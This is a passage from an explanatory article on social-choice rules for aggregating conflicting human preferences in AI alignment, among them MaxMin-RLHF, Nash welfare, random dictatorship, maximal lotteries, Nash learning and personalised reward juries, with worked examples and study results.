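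These studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so the numbers don't describe current systems. The studies also can't show how much of a gap comes from averaging, since the training text, the choice of annotators and the developer's instructions all affect a model's opinions. When training narrows a model's answers, it moves them towards the majority view among the people who supplied the comparisons, which may be a minority view among the public. A gap in opinions also doesn't measure satisfaction or harm. A 70-year-old widow may be happy with an assistant that doesn't share her politics, while one that shares them may give her poor advice about her pension.

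## Aggregation rules other than averaging

In the case of the 100 people, an AI system can choose behaviour A with probability $p$ and behaviour B otherwise, and different aggregation rules lead to different values of $p$. The table sets each person's utility to zero for the option they like less, so each of the ninety gets an average utility of $0.1p$ and each of the ten gets $2(1-p)$.

| Rule | What it looks for | Probability of A | Each of the ninety gets | Each of the ten gets | Total |
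|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | The highest total utility | 0 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Minimising the largest loss | The smallest loss for whoever loses most, compared with their preferred option | about 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.905 | 19.5 |
| Nash welfare | The highest product of everyone's utilities | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Random choice of a person | Whatever a randomly drawn person prefers | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
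| Maximising the lowest utility | The most for whoever gets least | about 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 9.5 |
| Maximal lottery | A policy that no other policy beats in a majority vote | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 9 |

The last row assumes that everyone reliably picks the option they truly prefer.

### Two ways to protect the worst-off

Maximising the lowest utility and minimising the largest loss both aim to protect whoever does worst, yet one chooses A about 95% of the time and the other about 5%. The ninety can never get more than 0.1 each, so maximising the lowest utility treats them as the worst-off until the ten have almost nothing. It raises $p$ until everyone gets the same:

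$$0.1p = 2(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{2}{2.1} \approx 0.95$$

Minimising the largest loss means measuring how much worse off each person is than under their preferred option. Each of the ninety loses $0.1(1-p)$ and each of the ten loses $2p$. The largest loss is smallest when these two losses are equal, at $p = 0.1/2.1 \approx 0.05$.

The rules give different results only because they measure utility from different zero points. Minimising the largest loss gives the same result as maximising the lowest utility when everyone's zero is their better option instead of their worse one. If everyone's zero is a coin toss between A and B, maximising the lowest utility gives $p = 0.5$. A developer can't work out which zero to use from people's choices, so someone has to decide whether to protect people who end up with little or people who give up a lot. Here the second aim is easier to defend, because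 the ninety would barely notice getting B.

Minimising the largest loss is also called minimax regret. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes it as a way to choose when a decision-maker's utilities are uncertain. In tests on artificial data, *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) found that each rule did better by its own measure. In both papers, the worst case is a set of utilities that might be correct. When the same mathematics is applied to a conflict between people, actual people take the place of those possible utilities.

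### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the idea of maximising the lowest utility to groups of annotators. If $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$, the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The developer needs to know in advance only how many groups there are and which person gave each label. Training starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that makes their choices most probable. It then refits each reward model to its annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round of policy training then adjusts the policy to raise the average score of whichever group has the lowest.

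In a first experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Standard RLHF made the reviews positive but longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF made them positive and short. These preferences were fairly easy to satisfy together, since a review can be both.

A larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 played the annotators, and the algorithm had sorted every annotator into the correct group by its fourth iteration. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu model. The table gives the results for the group that was in the minority whenever the two groups differed in size.

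| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, groups of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the last column. But they say they fitted their own reward models to an even mix of the two groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the advantage is 8, 2 and 3 points. Each figure comes from only 50 prompts and has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment shows more clearly that a single reward model can become worse at predicting the minority's choices when the majority is much larger. In the first pair, its accuracy on those choices fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% when the majority was ten times as large.

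The gap between those columns also points to a weakness in MaxMin-RLHF. A small minority supplies few labels, so its reward model may be inaccurate, in which case training optimizes the policy for preferences the group doesn't have. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by learning traits the groups share, so data from the majority can improve the minority's reward model. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute.

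A related method, group-robust DPO, avoids separate reward models. According to the survey *RLHF* (2025), it needs a demographic label for each comparison and gives more weight to whichever group's choices the model currently fits worst. But a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean low utility. Suppose the labels separate the ninety from the ten. If training favours either option, the model predicts the other group's choices worse than a coin toss would. The worst group's error is therefore smallest when training leaves the starting model's odds unchanged, however much the ten care.

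Even with accurate reward models, maximising the lowest utility places no limit on how much other groups can lose for a small gain to the worst-off group. For example, it would lower one group's utility from 0.9 to 0.6 to raise another's from 0.50 to 0.51. Which group counts as the worst-off also depends on the zero point of each group's utility scale, which preference comparisons can't determine.

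Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a compromise that maximises total utility while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. If the floor is set as high as everyone can reach, this becomes the max-min rule. If the floor is what each person would get from a coin toss between A and B, the system chooses A half the time and the total is 14.5. If each person may fall below that by up to half of the most they could gain above it, A's probability drops to 0.25 and the total rises to 17.25. Mathematically, a floor gives extra weight only to the people who would otherwise fall below it. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that soft constraints such as training penalties may fail silently, so a developer who trains towards the floor this way still has to check the result.

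### Nash welfare

Nash welfare comes from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. It multiplies people's utilities together, which amounts to adding up their logarithms:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_i \ln U_i(\pi)$$

Here $U_i(\pi)$ is the average utility that person $i$ gets from policy $\pi$. Doubling all of one person's utilities adds $\ln 2$ to the total for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The rule therefore doesn't need a common unit of utility. In the running case, the strengths of 0.1 and 2 drop out, leaving $90\ln p + 10\ln(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.9$ and would be even if the ten cared a thousand times as much.

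To train a model this way, a developer would fit a reward model to each group and then adjust the policy in the direction

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{U_g(\pi)}\,\nabla U_g(\pi)$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\nabla U_g$ is the change in the policy that raises the group's utility fastest. Someone whose utility is 0.1 gets ten times as much weight as someone whose utility is 1. The worse off people are, the more the rule favours them, but it never ignores everyone else as the max-min rule does.

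The developer must know who gave each label and must choose a zero point for each person, usually what that person would get without an agreement. This choice can greatly change the result. If everyone valued both behaviours one unit more, nobody's choices would change, but $p$ would fall from 0.9 to 0.35, and with two extra units the system would choose B every time. When every option leaves people far above their zero points, the differences between options are proportionally small, and maximizing the product gives almost the same result as maximizing the sum.

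There is less experimental evidence for Nash welfare than for the other rules. Wojtowicz and colleagues left it out of their comparison, as did Maura-Rivero and colleagues. But a similar rule has shaped a real model. The measure that selected statements for the public's constitution in 2023 is a Nash product in which each opinion group counts once, whatever its size. If the group of ninety and the group of ten each counted once, the rule would choose A half the time.

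### Choosing a person at random

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and chooses the option that person prefers. The developer sets each person's chance of being drawn before collecting preferences. The developer needs to know only which option each person prefers, so the rule doesn't require measuring people's preferences on a common scale.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe two ways to build such a system. The obvious one is to train a small add-on to the model for each person and pick an add-on at random for each question. The other puts the whole lottery into a single model. To show that this is possible, they suppose that every question $z$ has two possible answers and that people value answers by adding up weighted features, such as warmth or length. The list $\alpha_z$ records how the two answers differ in each feature, and $\theta$ contains the model's weights. The model's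 impact is then

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z\cdot\theta) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

A model's impact is how much more of each feature its choices deliver than random choices would. Multiplying the impact on each feature by the weight a person gives that feature, then adding the results, gives that person's average gain over random answers. Two models with the same impact therefore serve every person equally well on average. Drawing a person at random and following their preferences produces the average of the impacts that different people would like best. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match this average exactly or as closely as the developer wants.

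The single model matches the lottery over the whole mix of questions, but on any one question it may choose an answer more or less often than the lottery would. The method also requires the developer to know roughly which questions users will ask and to describe answers by features that capture what people care about.

Random choice never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite, while Nash welfare would if everyone valued it nearly as much as their favourite. Random choice also acts on rare extreme preferences. If one person in a thousand wants an assistant to help write threats, the assistant will help with about a thousand of every million such requests. To prevent this, a developer would have to rule out some answers before drawing a person at random, and so would again have to decide which preferences to exclude.

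### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a policy that no other policy beats in a majority comparison. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer answer $y$ to answer $z$, minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. Policy $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if, for every rival policy $\pi'$,

$$\sum_y\sum_z \pi(y)\,M(y,z)\,\pi'(z) \;\ge\; 0$$

A maximal lottery gives an answer a probability of one if it beats every other answer head to head. When majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability among several answers. Suppose 25% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and 35% rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 20 percentage points, Y beats Z by 30, and Z beats X by 50. The maximal lottery gives X 30%, Y 50% and Z 20%. Each answer wins as often as it loses against this mixture, so no alternative can do better than draw. The probabilities needn't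 match the share of people who favour each answer. Z gets only 20%, although it is the favourite of 35% of people.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a language model towards such a lottery. Despite its name, it is unrelated to Nash welfare. The developer first trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people choose one over the other. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. The language model's policy is then trained against a rival policy to find a Nash equilibrium, where neither can win more often by changing its answers. The method needs only anonymous comparisons.

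Maura-Rivero and colleagues used their population of people choosing colours to test a version called Self-Play Preference Optimization, in which the language model competes against its own answers. The trained model chose blue, the majority's favourite, almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When preferences formed a cycle, it named each colour about a third of the time. The test had only three possible answers, each one word long. Long answers are harder because the preference model must predict the outcome of a vast number of possible pairings.

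Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per person. The central step is an inequality. Suppose someone values the policy's answer at $u$ and a rival answer at $v$, both between 0 and 1. The chance that they choose the policy's answer, minus the chance that they choose the rival, satisfies

$$2\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big)-1 \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2}\,u \;-\; \big(2\sigma(\eta)-1\big)\,v$$

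Now let the rival answers come from the policy with the highest possible average utility, $W^*$. Nash learning's policy doesn't lose to any rival on average, so the average of the left side is at least zero. The average of the right side must then be at least zero too. If $W$ is the average utility of Nash learning's policy, this gives

$$\frac{W^*}{W} \;\le\; \frac{\eta/2}{2\sigma(\eta)-1} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

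The right side is exactly the lower bound that applies to every rule. The proof still works if both policies must stay close to the starting model, because it compares them under the same limit. The proof also doesn't depend on which answers the developer chose to compare, a protection that standard RLHF lacks.

The guarantee can hold even when a minority gets nothing. With only two options, Nash learning chooses whichever option receives more answers, so in the running case it always chooses B at $\eta = 1$ and always chooses A at $\eta = 10$. A stable majority of 51% always gets the option it prefers. The bound also covers only the average over the whole population, so it does not limit how low a particular group's utility can fall.

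### Several reward models in place of one

All the rules so far produce one policy for everyone. A developer can instead keep several reward models and choose one when a question arrives. The system might generate several answers, score them with the chosen reward model and return the highest-scoring one, or it might have a separate policy for each reward model.

One way to select a reward model is to sort people into clusters and use the model for the cluster that best matches the current user's earlier choices. Park and colleagues treat the number of clusters as a trade-off. With more clusters, each reward model combines fewer people who disagree and so fits its members more closely, but it learns from fewer comparisons.

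*Pairwise calibrated rewards for pluralistic alignment* (2025) suggests an approach that doesn't require knowing who gave each label. A collection of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that score the first answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. In the running case, nine of the ten reward models would score A higher. If the system picked a reward model at random for each question, it would choose A 90% of the time, just as if it had picked a person at random. This assumes that annotators reliably choose the answer they prefer. At $\eta = 1$, if the collection matched their actual answers, the system would choose A only 48.4% of the time.

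Reward models can match the population's split on every pair of answers without resembling real people. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X. Every pair splits evenly, and Y is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them Y, X, Z and half rank them Z, X, Y, but Y is then the favourite of half the population. The same data would therefore be consistent with a system that never answers Y and one that answers Y half the time. Labels that identify the annotator would distinguish the two cases, because they show which choices the same person made.

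### Personalisation and its limits

Personalisation fits a reward model to each user. Fitting a complete model to one person would take too many comparisons, so Park and colleagues learn a set of features from everyone's data and estimate only how much weight each person gives them. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a person's weights.

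When each person's answer affects only that person, personalisation can beat any single policy. If the ninety get A and the ten get B, the total utility in the running case is 29, compared with 20 for the best policy that treats everyone alike. It also becomes less important to compare utilities between people, since nobody has to give anything up.

Brodkey and colleagues take a middle course and let a policy depend on the groups a user belongs to, such as an age band or people who work from home. Groups overlap, and a separate policy for every combination would be impractical because twenty yes-or-no memberships allow more than a million combinations. Their method keeps a distribution over answers for each group. Each time a person makes a comparison, it combines the distributions for all of that person's groups, then updates those distributions based on the choice.

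They prove that, with enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population. The data required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest one. If the smallest group makes up 1% of users, the guarantee requires about ten times as many total comparisons as if it makes up 10%. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, the best possible value for a single answer. It is therefore much more useful to group people by labels that predict what they like than by labels chosen only because they are easy to collect.

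These guarantees assume that a person's utility depends only on the answers that person receives. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write to a tenant he wants to move out. An intimidating letter gives him 0.5 more utility than a polite one and the tenant 3 less. A system that has learned his preferences will write the intimidating letter. If the tenant uses the same assistant, it can help her write an excellent reply, but this personalised help doesn't undo the harm.

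Personalisation therefore has its own aggregation rule, which gives the user's preferences full weight and everyone else's none. This is reasonable for a choice between blunt and gentle answers, but hard to justify for the letter, where the developer has to decide how much the tenant counts. A utilitarian sum over the two people would always choose the polite letter, while letting one of them decide at random would choose the intimidating letter half the time. A rule that protects tenants whatever landlords want would avoid both measuring preferences and choosing a person at random. The same difficulty arises when many people share one decision, such as who may book a town's public halls, because the system can't give each of them a different outcome.

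### A jury that changes over time

Freedman proposes using personal reward models, each fitted to one person, even when the system must give a single answer. At use time, a language model writes several different answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can inspect each model's vote and see how another jury or voting rule would change the result, which is impossible when a single reward model has already merged everyone's labels.

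Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to the jurors' next choices. Adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the outcome under this rule, because jurors who agree don't end up splitting their votes.

Jury size also affects how much influence a minority has. If the system draws jurors at random from the 100 people and each votes for the option they prefer, a single juror chooses A 90% of the time, three jurors about 97% of the time, and eleven about 99.97%. A small jury works like choosing one person at random, while a large one works like majority rule. A developer who enlarges the jury to make results more stable therefore also reduces the influence of the ten people in the minority.

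The pipeline is also meant to keep up with changing values. Freedman imagines that researchers at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where artificial intelligence got its name, had built a powerful system and aligned it with the values of their time. Its continued use would have held later generations to those values. To avoid this, the developer periodically asks new people a small selection of the original questions. The reward models' shared features stay fixed, so the developer only has to estimate the new people's weights before they can join the jury.

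Freedman tested a simple version on artificial annotators representing the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The annotators weighted six moral concerns, including care, equality and authority. Three quarters of the sixteenth-century group were traditionalists who gave heavy weight to authority and purity. The tests showed that the jury's membership and the voting rule can each substantially change which answer wins, but they can't show how well the pipeline would follow a real change in public opinion.

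Keeping the features fixed makes updates easier but limits which preferences the jury can capture. If nobody in the original data disagreed about the treatment of animals, the shared features may not represent it, and new jurors who care about it could not express that. Jurors can also vote only on answers the language model has written. Developers can reduce both problems by adding features and checking the range of candidate answers, but they would have to collect more data.

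### Comparisons on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of these rules on preferences collected from people. Their four datasets cover kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot answers.

On chatbot answers, the other rules served some participants worse than random answers would. Setting a floor kept everyone from falling below it but reduced the average gain, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of this reduction came from a small number of people whose unusual preferences could be satisfied only by giving many others worse answers. Whether this justifies lowering the floor depends on whether those people stand to lose something important or just have unusual tastes, and we can't tell which from the comparisons.

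When participants' choices were highly consistent, picking a person at random spread benefits more evenly than the other rules did. This rule lost less of the possible total utility where majorities were larger. People choosing between chatbot answers or self-driving car outcomes often wanted opposite things, while people in the kidney and food data mostly agreed about what was better but differed in how much it mattered.

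In the coffee experiment by Brodkey and colleagues, the group-based policy had lower distortion than Nash learning in every group, not just the worst-served one. This result supports using different policies for different groups when people only want different things for themselves. The experiment didn't test a case where serving one group harms another.

Both studies calculated what each rule would do with a fixed set of options or features, and neither trained a chatbot on real people's preferences and compared the results. Experiments that did train language models, such as those on MaxMin-RLHF and maximal lotteries, used small models and simulated preferences. They show that the methods can work as intended, but not which rule people would prefer in a system they use every day.

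None of these studies identifies a developer that trains a released assistant with MaxMin-RLHF, random choice of a person or Nash learning. Several of the researchers who worked on maximal lotteries were at Google DeepMind, but that isn't evidence that Google uses the method in its products. Halpern and colleagues report that majority labels remain common. Developers rarely publish enough detail to show exactly how they combine preferences.

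Limited forms of personalisation are already common. Brodkey and colleagues point to custom instructions, settings and stored memories, which can give each user shorter answers or a different tone without a separate reward model. These features work within limits the developer sets for everyone, so the developer still decides how much to protect other people from a user's requests.
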